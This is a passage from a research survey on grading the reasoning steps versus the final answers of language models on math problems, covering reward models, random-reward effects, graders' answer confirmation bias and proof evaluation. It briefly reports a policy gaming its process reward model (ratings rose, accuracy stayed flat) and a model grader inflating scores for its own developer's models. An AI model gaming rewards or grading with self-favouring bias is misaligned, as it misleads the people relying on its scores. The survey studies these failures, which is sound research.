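The clearest result is that relying on the PRM alone was harmful. When the policy trained on the multiplied score, the PRM's rating rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed flat, and the wrong solutions it rated highly tended to be longer and wordier. This supports DeepSeek's worry, although the same PRM did no such harm when used as a fallback.

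The bottom two rows use the same PRM on the same kind of group, so the 1.1-point difference between them isolates the value of keeping the steps separate. VeriGate's three-point gain over using answers only also includes the benefit of having any signal for problems that the policy never solves. Dr. GRPO, a correction to GRPO that uses no step scores, averaged 26.6% in the same experiments.

Agrawal and colleagues' headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative gains, so a rise on AMC from 15.1% to 27.7% counts as 84%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the headline gain is 12%, but the gain in percentage points is 1.6. Its 50% relative gain on AIME, which has 30 questions, comes from one more correct answer.

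They also argue that VeriGate improves reasoning. On difficult problems, the PRM used in training scored VeriGate's solutions lower than the PRM-only policy's (0.20 against 0.51), but Math-Shepherd's PRM scored them higher (0.14 against 0.03). This is good evidence that the PRM-only policy had overfitted to its training PRM. It is weaker evidence that VeriGate's steps are sound, because Math-Shepherd's labels come from final answers and its PRM misses most mistakes in solutions that reach the correct answer. Neither policy solved more than 2% of the difficult problems.

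VeriGate's fallback might help because the PRM recognises promising steps, or because almost any training signal helps a policy that is otherwise not improving. The second explanation is a serious possibility for Qwen models. Replacing the PRM's scores with random ones would test it.

### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

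It is surprising that random rewards have any effect, because updates based on a reward unrelated to the text should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose one update can raise a probability by at most 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach that limit, because probabilities stop at 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 cannot go above 0.012. The limit therefore restricts rare choices more than common ones, and training strengthens what the model already tends to do. Qwen already tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

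*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the effect, including with rewards based on wrong answers, but suggests a different explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The base model's starting score was probably also too low because the test's prompt format hurt its performance, so some of the apparent learning would be the model adapting to the format. The instruction-tuned version, which was already adapted to the format, gained very little.

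Contamination and formatting do not seem to fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and that clipping under random rewards mostly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi also cite gains on models outside the Qwen family, and treat the question as open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect to find out what a model can nearly do already. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 model trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The result depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The instruction apparently prompted the model to behave as if it were solving a problem, and some of the random updates reinforced that behaviour.

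Given these findings, an improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward in the step-reward experiments by Palandye and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Agrawal and colleagues, which all trained Qwen2.5 models. Comparing two trained models is safer, but two rewards can also differ in how strongly they amplify a model's existing habits. This problem affects Kim and colleagues' results less, because they include a Llama model and because the step reward changed the analysis while accuracy stayed the same.

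### Counting only right answers with sound traces

Checking the traces is a better test of whether answer rewards improve reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a metric for this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They were trying to explain why models trained by RLVR usually beat their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but lose that advantage when each gets many. Yue and colleagues had found that with many attempts, the base models catch up and eventually overtake the trained models, which suggested that RLVR only makes existing solutions easier to find.

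The usual metric, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *K* solutions has the right answer. As *K* grows, guessing becomes much more likely to succeed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. CoT-Pass@K counts a problem as solved only if at least one solution has both a right answer and a correct trace.

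Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up under Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K for every *K* up to 1,024. When they repeated this kind of training and examined the model during it, they found that correct traces became more common early on. Answer rewards seem to have improved the steps without anyone judging them during training.

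This result depends on a small language model, derived from DeepSeek-R1, that judged the traces. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. If the judge sometimes accepted lucky guesses, that would mostly have helped the base model, which made more of them, so that error would not explain the trained model's lead. If the judge was too strict on the base model's shorter or less complete solutions, that could explain part of the lead.

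They also offer a proof. Let α be the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, β the same chance for an incorrect trace, *c* the share of traces that are correct, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

correct traces: (1 − *c*)(α − β) / σ

incorrect traces: −*c*(α − β) / σ.

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so answer rewards favour correct traces on average. Suppose 40% of traces are correct, and 90% of correct traces and 30% of incorrect traces reach the right answer. The average advantages are then about +0.72 and −0.48.

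However, the proof treats all incorrect traces as one group. In the same example, 54% of solutions earn the reward overall. A particular faulty shortcut that reaches the right answer 80% of the time has an average advantage of about +0.52, so GRPO would make it more common even while discouraging faulty reasoning in general.

This is compatible with both the improvement Wen and colleagues reported and the deterioration Kim and colleagues reported. Their starting points also differed. Wen and colleagues began with a base model that often guessed, whereas Kim and colleagues began with models that had just learned to write consistent analyses, and the outcome reward did not reward those models for staying consistent.

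## Experiments on graders: does a correct answer hide a bad step?

Because a language model judged the traces to be sound more often, Wen and colleagues concluded that answer rewards had improved the reasoning. But a trace includes its final answer, and a grader that knows the right answer, or can work it out, may be more lenient towards the steps that lead to it. This tendency, called *answer confirmation bias*, would make its step grades partly reflect whether the final answer is correct.

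Testing whether a correct answer hides a bad step from a grader requires flawed solutions with correct answers, which collections of annotated errors often lack. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains expert-checked solutions in fields including medicine, mathematics and coding, but focuses on errors serious enough to lead to a wrong conclusion. A grader can catch those errors by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the steps.

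### Planted flaws behind right answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset on which this shortcut fails. They took sound solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench and introduced a flaw into each while keeping the answer. The dataset is called VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning", and the team checked all 1,001 items by hand.

| Flaw | What the team changed | Items |
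|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on information it was never given | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Removed an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had Gemini 3 Flash write a grand-sounding solution that asserts the answer instead of deriving it | 256 |

There were also two control sets of 861 solutions each. One contained sound solutions with right answers, and the other flawed solutions with wrong answers. Graders gave every solution a mark from 0 to 3. The team counted a grade as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3. Graders also solved the original problems.

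Nine reasoning models took the full test. The team recruited 195 adults in the United States to work on a smaller set of 240 items based on GSM8K. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, all based on different problems, and earned a small bonus for every correct response. The team also tested three PRMs and Jev, a model that scores a whole solution at once.

| Grader | Problems solved | Sound solutions passed | Flawed, wrong answer: rejected | Flawed, right answer: rejected |
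|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models | 94.7% or more | 90.5% or more | 97.4% or more | 25.2–83.4% |
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Three PRMs and Jev | – | 79.3–89.8% | 69.5–93.8% | 41.6–67.8% |

The reasoning models rejected almost every flawed solution with a wrong answer, but did much worse when the answer was correct. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4%.

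Sun and colleagues emphasise that people did only 6.3 points worse at grading these solutions than at solving problems. But people also rejected 16.9% of the sound solutions, so some of their success came from a general tendency to reject. Subtracting each grader's rejection rate for sound solutions from its rate for flawed ones leaves people with a margin of about 58 points, GPT-5 with 42 to 48, and Claude Fable 5 with at least 74. People also had an easier test, because they graded only solutions to grade-school problems, while the models' results include MATH problems, on which the models did worse. The best models are therefore probably better than these participants at spotting the flaws, though they fall much further short of their own near-perfect scores on the other tasks.

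### Are the planted flaws really flaws?

These results depend on whether all four changes make a solution invalid. In one item, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The altered solution goes straight from the 40 miles left after the first stop to the 25 miles between the stops, omitting the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the omission, called it minor and gave full marks. Some teachers surely would too, because every statement in the solution is true and the reader can easily fill the gap. People scored close to chance on solutions with a missing step.

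Shuffled solutions raise a similar doubt. One, about a 52-hour television marathon, uses the total for the first three days before calculating it. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" but found no real flaw. The solution arguably passes if validity means that the reader can check every claim, but it fails if each step must follow from the ones before it.

The grading instructions settled this question for shuffled solutions by including one as an example, scored 1 out of 3. They had no example of a solution with a missing step. They listed "logical leaps" as a fault, but the top mark was for accurate and complete answers, and a solution with a small gap can look accurate and complete.

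Unclear instructions don't explain everything, however. For a closer study of open-weight models, Sun and colleagues wrote a shorter prompt stating that any logical gap makes a solution incorrect, even if the answer is right. These models still rejected few of the solutions with shuffled or missing steps:

| Model | Circular | Missing premise | Shuffled | Missing step | Average of all four | Average of circular and missing premise |
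|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 93.7% | 68.2% | 22.8% | 41.1% | 56.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.3% | 63.0% | 17.2% | 13.7% | 45.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100.0% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 37.5% | 65.2% | 86.6% |

Dropping the two disputed flaws raises the detection rate by 21 to 30 points. Much of the apparent failure therefore comes from graders not enforcing a strict standard of presentation. That matters if the instructions demand the standard, but it is a different error from accepting a false statement.

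Passing a solution that relies on a missing premise is harder to excuse, and these models passed between 27% and 37% of such solutions. But these cases are poor examples of answer confirmation, because a grader can't confirm an answer by solving a problem that lacks a necessary fact unless it guesses the fact or has memorized the original question from its training data.

Even the circular solutions aren't always clear-cut. In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks, but it also says that 20 is the value that completes the set of 60 when doubled to give the cars. GPT-6 Astra read this as *t* + 2*t* = 60 and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues call this reading a rationalisation because the student never wrote the equation. But the solution expresses the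 equation in words, so the model's reading seems generous rather than invented.

### Swapping the answer inside the grader

The two sets of flawed solutions differ in more than their answers. The ones with wrong answers contain ordinary mistakes, such as arithmetic slips and misread questions, which may be easier to spot than a missing step. Comparing the sets therefore can't show that the right answer caused the leniency.

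Sun and colleagues addressed this with *causal patching*, which changes the answer while leaving the steps alone. They used flawed solutions that an open-weight model had wrongly passed, and the procedure had three stages:

1. They added 1 to the final answer, so that 25 became 26, and ran the model on this altered solution.
2. They saved the model's activations at the answer, meaning the numbers by which each layer of the network represents that piece of text.
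3. They ran the model on the original solution, replaced its activations at the answer with the saved ones, and let it write its evaluation.

The model still received the original text, but internally it represented a wrong answer. The team counted how often the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect", and compared this with how often it changed when they rewrote the answer in the text instead.

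| Model | Answer rewritten | Activations swapped in all layers | Activations swapped in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The verdict clearly depends on the answer. Swapping every layer adds little evidence for this, since it is almost the same as rewriting the text. The single-layer results are more informative because they show that swapping one layer's representation of the answer can be enough to change the verdict.

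However, a grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer, so a changed verdict doesn't mean that the grader has now noticed the planted flaw. In one of the team's examples, GPT-oss-20B first approved a circular piece of algebra. After the swap it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the excerpt of its reasoning doesn't mention the circularity. The experiment shows that a right answer is often necessary for these solutions to pass. It doesn't show how many of the flaws the grader would find if it couldn't see the answer at all. (*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plans to have human annotators read the reasoning with the answer masked first, to reduce hindsight bias.)

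The team also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether a solution is valid. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on solutions that the model had graded correctly, and below 50% on flawed solutions that it had wrongly passed. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that a right answer corrupts the model's representation of validity. But in the probe's training examples, the model had passed every valid solution and failed every flawed one. The probe may therefore have learned to predict the model's verdict rather than validity, and would then fail wherever the verdict was wrong.

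A probe trained on all the cases, including the wrongly passed ones, classified 84.0% of the shuffled solutions as invalid, although GPT-oss-20B itself rejected only 22.8%. The model's activations apparently carried information about the disorder, but this didn't affect the verdict. Answer confirmation bias could explain this, or the model could have detected the disorder and treated it as harmless.

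The graders' written reasoning somewhat supports the idea of a bias. The graders often solved the problem first and then checked that the answers matched. They excused or overlooked flaws much less often when the team swapped in a wrong answer. Another language model classified these behaviours and agreed with human labels about three quarters of the time. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes causes the bias, but they did not compare models with different kinds of training.

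### Why PRMs accept wrong steps

The best PRM in the VAIR study, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers, even though PRMs are trained to judge steps. The three PRMs and Jev caught 74% to 91% of the circular solutions but only 18% to 49% of those with a missing step. A PRM scores the steps it is given, and when someone deletes a step, every remaining step may still be true.

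Sun and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo labels contribute to the problem. A strong completer can fill a gap or reorder scrambled steps and still reach the right answer, so the flawed step gets a good label. This fits the results in ProcessBench, where the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data did poorly on solutions with a flawed step but a correct answer.

But a PRM can also rate steps too highly for reasons unrelated to the final answer. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, attribute this to an imbalance in the training labels. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct throughout, but 73.1% of individual steps are correct, because a wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake. A PRM trained on such labels can do fairly well by rating a step correct whenever the step is hard to judge.

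On PRMBench, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of the incorrect ones. GenPRM, by contrast, accepted just 52.3% of the correct steps and rejected 73.9% of the incorrect ones.

The paper's remedy, PRISM, trains a PRM on comparisons between steps. Each comparison has a good step and a bad step that follow the same partial solution. If *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the PRM's scores for the two, training minimises

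−log σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the bad step scores higher than the good one. Because every comparison has one step of each kind, the PRM can't do well by favouring "correct" in general.

PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. The team expanded these to roughly 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as bad steps. For example, stating the roots of a quadratic equation before simplifying it counts as bad even if the roots are right. On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

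These extra pairs follow the strict view of the disputed VAIR flaws, that a true statement is a bad step if it comes too early. PRISM might therefore do well on solutions with shuffled or missing steps, but it might also penalise an expert who reasonably skips a line.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that accepting bad solutions does more harm than rejecting good ones. Suppose a share *p* of the policy's solutions is good, and the reward model accepts every good solution and a share α of the bad ones. Best-of-N then picks one of the accepted solutions, and as N grows, the chance that it is good approaches

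*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × α).

If *p* is 0.3 and α is 0.5, this limit is 0.46, and more samples can't raise it. If the reward model instead accepts no bad solutions but rejects half of the good ones, the chance approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, because eventually one of them will be a good solution that the model accepts.

The theorem treats each kind of error separately, but real reward models make both. If the reward model also rejects a share β of the good solutions, the same reasoning gives a limit of

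*p*(1 − β) / (*p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*) × α).

With α and β both at 0.5, the limit falls to 0.3, which is no better than picking at random. Rejecting good solutions is harmless in the long run only if the reward model never accepts bad ones.

### How often right answers contain wrong steps

If a grader's errors depend on whether the final answer is correct, they distort estimates of how often models are right for the wrong reasons. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team checked solutions by hand instead of using a model grader. They sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solutions with correct final answers and found that a substantial share contained wrong steps. The share grew as the problems got harder, from GSM8K to Omni-MATH.

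In contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that mismatches between the answer and the reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare several models' solutions with reference solutions. They argue that invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right answer because a mathematics problem has so many possible answers.

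The other task was judging which of two responses to a user is better. A random guess is right half the time, and correct verdicts often came with poor reasons. The critique was counted as flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a smaller specialised model. These figures may be too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it was not similar enough to the one a person had written, and people can have different good reasons for the same preference.

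The number of possible answers probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks, but it doesn't explain the disagreement over mathematics, where ProcessBench's annotators found wrong steps in 18.8% of the MATH solutions that reached the right answer.

Difficulty accounts for the rise within ProcessBench and within the Qwen team's sample. It is a less likely explanation for the difference between ProcessBench and Wang, Wang and colleagues, because both used MATH problems. That difference more likely comes from the models that generated the solutions. ProcessBench's solutions came from open models of 2024, some of them weak, and a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on the same problems. The frontier models that Yeadon and colleagues tested had a lower rate on very hard physics than the 2024 models had on MATH.

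Gemini's leniency could also have lowered the measured rate, especially as the later Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 21.1% of the VAIR flaws. But a grader that misses a fifth of the flaws would only reduce a true rate of 18.8% to about 15%. It would have to miss almost nine in ten to reduce the rate to 2%. A grader could miss that many if natural errors are subtler than planted ones, but the reference solutions should have made them easier to find. In a separate test on 49 critiques of responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly 73% of the time on its own and 92% of the time when it compared the main points with those in a human critique.

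The standard for what counts as flawed probably matters too. ProcessBench's annotators looked for any wrong step, including errors that the solution later corrects. A grader asked whether the reasoning is valid overall might ignore those errors.

The share of correct answers found to have flawed reasoning depends heavily on how flaws are measured. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning in 55.4% of three small models' correct answers on GSM8K, about sixteen times the 3.5% found in ProcessBench. It identifies flaws using an automatic score with a cut-off of 0.8. Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest rate of the three models, 62.7%, possibly because it writes longer solutions with more chances for error.

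When flaws are rare, a grader's false alarms can matter more than the flaws it misses. Suppose a grader misses a fifth of flawed solutions and wrongly rejects a tenth of sound ones. If the true rate is 3.5%, it will report

0.8 × 3.5% + 0.1 × 96.5% = 12.5%.

If the true rate is 51.8%, as on Omni-MATH, the grader will report 46.3%. It therefore overestimates the rate on easy questions and underestimates it on hard ones.

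### When the steps are the product

Readers of a proof want the steps, and there may be no final answer to check. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Leading models already matched top human competitors in contests that check only numerical answers. Each model attempted every USAMO problem four times, and two expert judges marked each proof out of seven.

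The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven scored 2.0 or less. USAMO is harder than the contests with numerical answers, so this gap reflects both difficulty and grading method. Problem 5 gives a clearer view because it asks for both an answer and a proof. Solvers must find all positive integers *k* for which a certain expression is always a whole number. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven. In one attempt, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. Models also tended to check a few small cases and assert that the pattern always holds, which can earn full marks when only the answer is graded.

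*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compares the two kinds of grading on the same problems by collecting solutions with correct final answers and grading their proofs by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy but differed considerably in how often their proofs were valid. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reports a similar problem on olympiad questions, where "proof by example" and trial and error were more common in solutions that had a final answer.

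Proofs also show that graders can be lenient without a right answer to mislead them. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a verified solution, and had them grade the same proofs:

| Author of the proofs | People | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
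| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

The grader o3-mini ranked QwQ first of the eleven models, although the human judges gave it almost no points. The grader o4-mini was closer to the judges, but it gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than others, after adjusting for the human marks. Most USAMO problems have no final answer to confirm, so answer confirmation bias can't explain most of this inflation. Looking complete may be enough to raise a proof's mark. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports this failure in a grader built on o3, which sometimes gave credit to proofs that had the expected sections and lemmas but also a fatal gap. However, that grader was more than one point too generous on 10.8% of proofs and more than one point too harsh on 12.2%, so its errors roughly balanced overall.

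Automatic proof grading has improved. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced a set of olympiad-level tests called IMO-Bench, compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The grader's average grade for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. These figures support using the grader to rank models. They are weaker evidence about its grades for individual proofs, because a grader that scored every proof three points higher than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation. The team recommends that humans continue to check individual grades.

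The models have improved even more. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, compared with the previous year's best of 30%. The grading also changed, with a jury of three models marking the 2026 proofs, according to Enterprise DNA. But official human judging shows the same progress. In 2025, the president of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) confirmed that Google DeepMind had scored 35 out of 42 (Dawn, 2025). In 2026, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu announced a perfect score under the IMO's official judging (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). For the strongest models, the gap between finding answers and proving them has essentially closed on olympiad problems.

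Research problems were still harder in mid-2026. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tested models on unpublished research-level questions and released its second batch of results on 10 June. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The graders accepted a proof as "basically correct" if it had only minor, easily fixed flaws. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* notes that some proofs were borderline. Even experts who judge the steps directly therefore face the question that VAIR's missing steps raised.

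### Checking research proofs step by step

A single verdict on a whole proof, like an outcome label, doesn't show which steps work. *ProofGap* (2026) breaks textbook proofs in mathematical analysis into small claims that the proof assistant Lean can check mechanically. Among the theorems that models failed to prove, 72% to 78% had at least one claim that the model could prove, and about a fifth had at least half of their claims proved.

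Most research proofs are not available in a form that Lean can check, so *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Yifeng Sun, 2026) tested whether a language model can check them step by step in ordinary language. The test used 21 AI-written proofs of problems from First Proof's first batch. Experts had accepted 11 and found fatal flaws in the other 10.

The checking agent splits a proof into steps and marks each one "open". It then tries to write out every step in more detail, recording what comes from the proof, what comes from outside theorems and what is trivial. The agent can mark a step "verified" only if it can support every outside theorem the step uses. It can mark a step "flawed" only if it can point to a specific error, and it must re-examine that error before rejecting the proof. It also rejects the proof if it stops making progress.

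This design changes two things at once, since the agent reads in smaller pieces and also keeps structured records. To separate them, Sun included a version that reads one sentence at a time without the records. A flawed proof counted as correctly judged only if the checker also identified a faulty step. The results are averages over three runs:

| Method | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
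|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4 | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| One sentence at a time, Codex 5.4 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Structured agent, Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Reading one sentence at a time accounts for the whole gain in total accuracy, about 2.7 proofs over the same model reading the whole proof at once. With the added structure, the model caught one more flawed proof and rejected one more sound one. That could be worthwhile for someone who needs to avoid accepting flawed proofs, but a difference of one proof in each direction is too small to show that the structure caused it.

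The agent made three wrong rejections because it was too literal. In one case, the proof assumed that a group was linear, which specialists take for granted but the general definition doesn't guarantee. The agent accepted this proof once it received the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. In the other two cases, it objected that a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal, which experts assume doesn't happen in practice.

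A much simpler method did better than all four. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" in each proof, it judged all 21 correctly in a single pass. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from First Proof material online, where the problems and expert comments are public. That is plausible, but the model and the wording of the request also changed. Giving GPT-5.4 the same request would help show whether checking in small steps is necessary or whether a better whole-proof prompt is enough.

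## Prompting studies that change the steps and score the answer

Sun's comparison of proof checkers did not show whether the choice of model or the wording of the request made the difference. The same doubt arises whenever researchers change a prompt instead of training a model. An instruction such as "check each step" tells the model how to work, so it concerns process, but researchers usually judge it by outcome, comparing how many final answers are right with and without it. More right answers don't show that the model checked its steps and caught mistakes, because a new prompt usually changes more than one thing.

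### What else changes with a prompt

| What may change along with the instruction | How it could produce more right answers |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | They show the model what a solution should look like |
| Output length | The model does more computation before it answers |
| Number of model calls | More attempts give more chances of a right answer |
| Answer format | The grading program can read more of the answers |
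| Stopping rule | The procedure ends before the model spoils a right answer |
| Access to the true answer | The model finds out that it was wrong and tries again |

The last row is *oracle feedback*, meaning information about the true answer that would be unavailable in real use. It makes a process instruction closer to outcome supervision, even though nobody trains the model.

Published systems often change several of these at once. In *PRIME*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that average accuracy on 86 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list or simulating a simple computer, rose from 26.8% to 93.8%. In their system, one agent carries out the steps, another checks them against the task's constraints, and a third decides when to go back. They also optimised the system with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. Their own tests suggest that repeated checking contributed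 most, which is plausible for tasks where one mistake makes every later step wrong. But the 67-point gain reflects all these changes combined, so it doesn't show how much a checking instruction would add by itself.

### Equations, dots and late explanations

One of the earliest prompting studies, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), was more careful than many that followed. It gave models eight examples before each test question. Each example in the standard prompt had a question and an answer, and the chain-of-thought prompt added written steps leading to the answer. Adding the steps raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

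The steps could have helped for several reasons, so Wei and colleagues tried three other prompts. One put only an equation before the answer. Another put a row of dots there, as many as the equation had characters. The last kept the written steps but moved them after the answer. These are the results for LaMDA, a smaller Google model, on four sets of word problems:

| What comes before the answer | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
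|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Written steps | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| Equation only | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Nothing (steps follow the answer) | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |

Moving the steps after the answer is the clearest of the three tests. The examples still contain the same reasoning, so any benefit from being reminded of relevant knowledge should remain, but the model can't use its own steps because it has to answer before writing them. Accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt, so worked reasoning in the examples is not enough to produce the gain.

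Having the model write a row of dots before it answers tests whether it simply needs more computation. The dots didn't help, so extra tokens alone are not enough, at least in that quantity. The test doesn't rule out computation in general, because the row was only as long as an equation, and written steps are usually several times longer. The model had also probably never learned to do anything useful while producing dots.

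How much an equation alone helps depends on the problems. On GSM8K it gave no benefit, so the gain from full steps there can't come merely from writing down the calculation. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn directly into an equation. On ASDiv, which has easier problems, an equation alone added 5.8 points, compared with 6.5 for full steps.

Their example is about a table tennis player, Mike, who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9. With the equation-only prompt, the model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which Wei and colleagues present as a wrong answer. The equation is invalid because it takes a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points, but its left side equals 9. If a calculator had corrected the arithmetic, a test that checks only final answers would have marked the response correct.

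Wei and colleagues also read the steps in 100 of LaMDA's solutions to GSM8K problems. Of the 50 with right answers, only one or two had reached the answer by luck (two in the main text, one in the appendix). Of the 50 with wrong answers, 46% were correct except for a minor mistake, such as a calculation error or a missing step, but these solutions get no credit when only the answer is checked.

They also had different people write the steps in the worked examples. LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 11.1% with a deliberately concise version to 17.6% with another writer's version. Every version beat the standard prompt, which makes the main result more convincing. However, the 6.5-point range is nearly as large as the 7.8-point gain from adding steps. If a study compares two prompting methods using one set of examples for each, a difference between writers could easily look like a difference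 between methods.

### Worked examples with invalid steps

If written steps help because they teach the model to reason, invalid steps should do harm. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version finds that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, which has no basis in the problem, to reach 39.

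They also shuffled parts of the steps or replaced them with irrelevant material. They tested each version on 800 GSM8K problems and, unusually for a prompting study, scored the steps as well as the answers. The step score is an F1 that measures how well the intermediate numbers in the model's solution match those in a reference solution.

| Steps in the worked examples | Right answers | Step score |
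|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | – |
| Valid | 48.5% | 48.3 |
| Invalid | 39.5% | 43.9 |
| Numbers shuffled | 35.8% | 39.2 |
| Wording from another problem | 32.8% | 34.0 |
| Numbers and wording shuffled | 23.1% | 29.4 |
| Numbers replaced at random | 27.5% | 26.2 |
| Numbers and wording both irrelevant | 11.0% | 11.9 |

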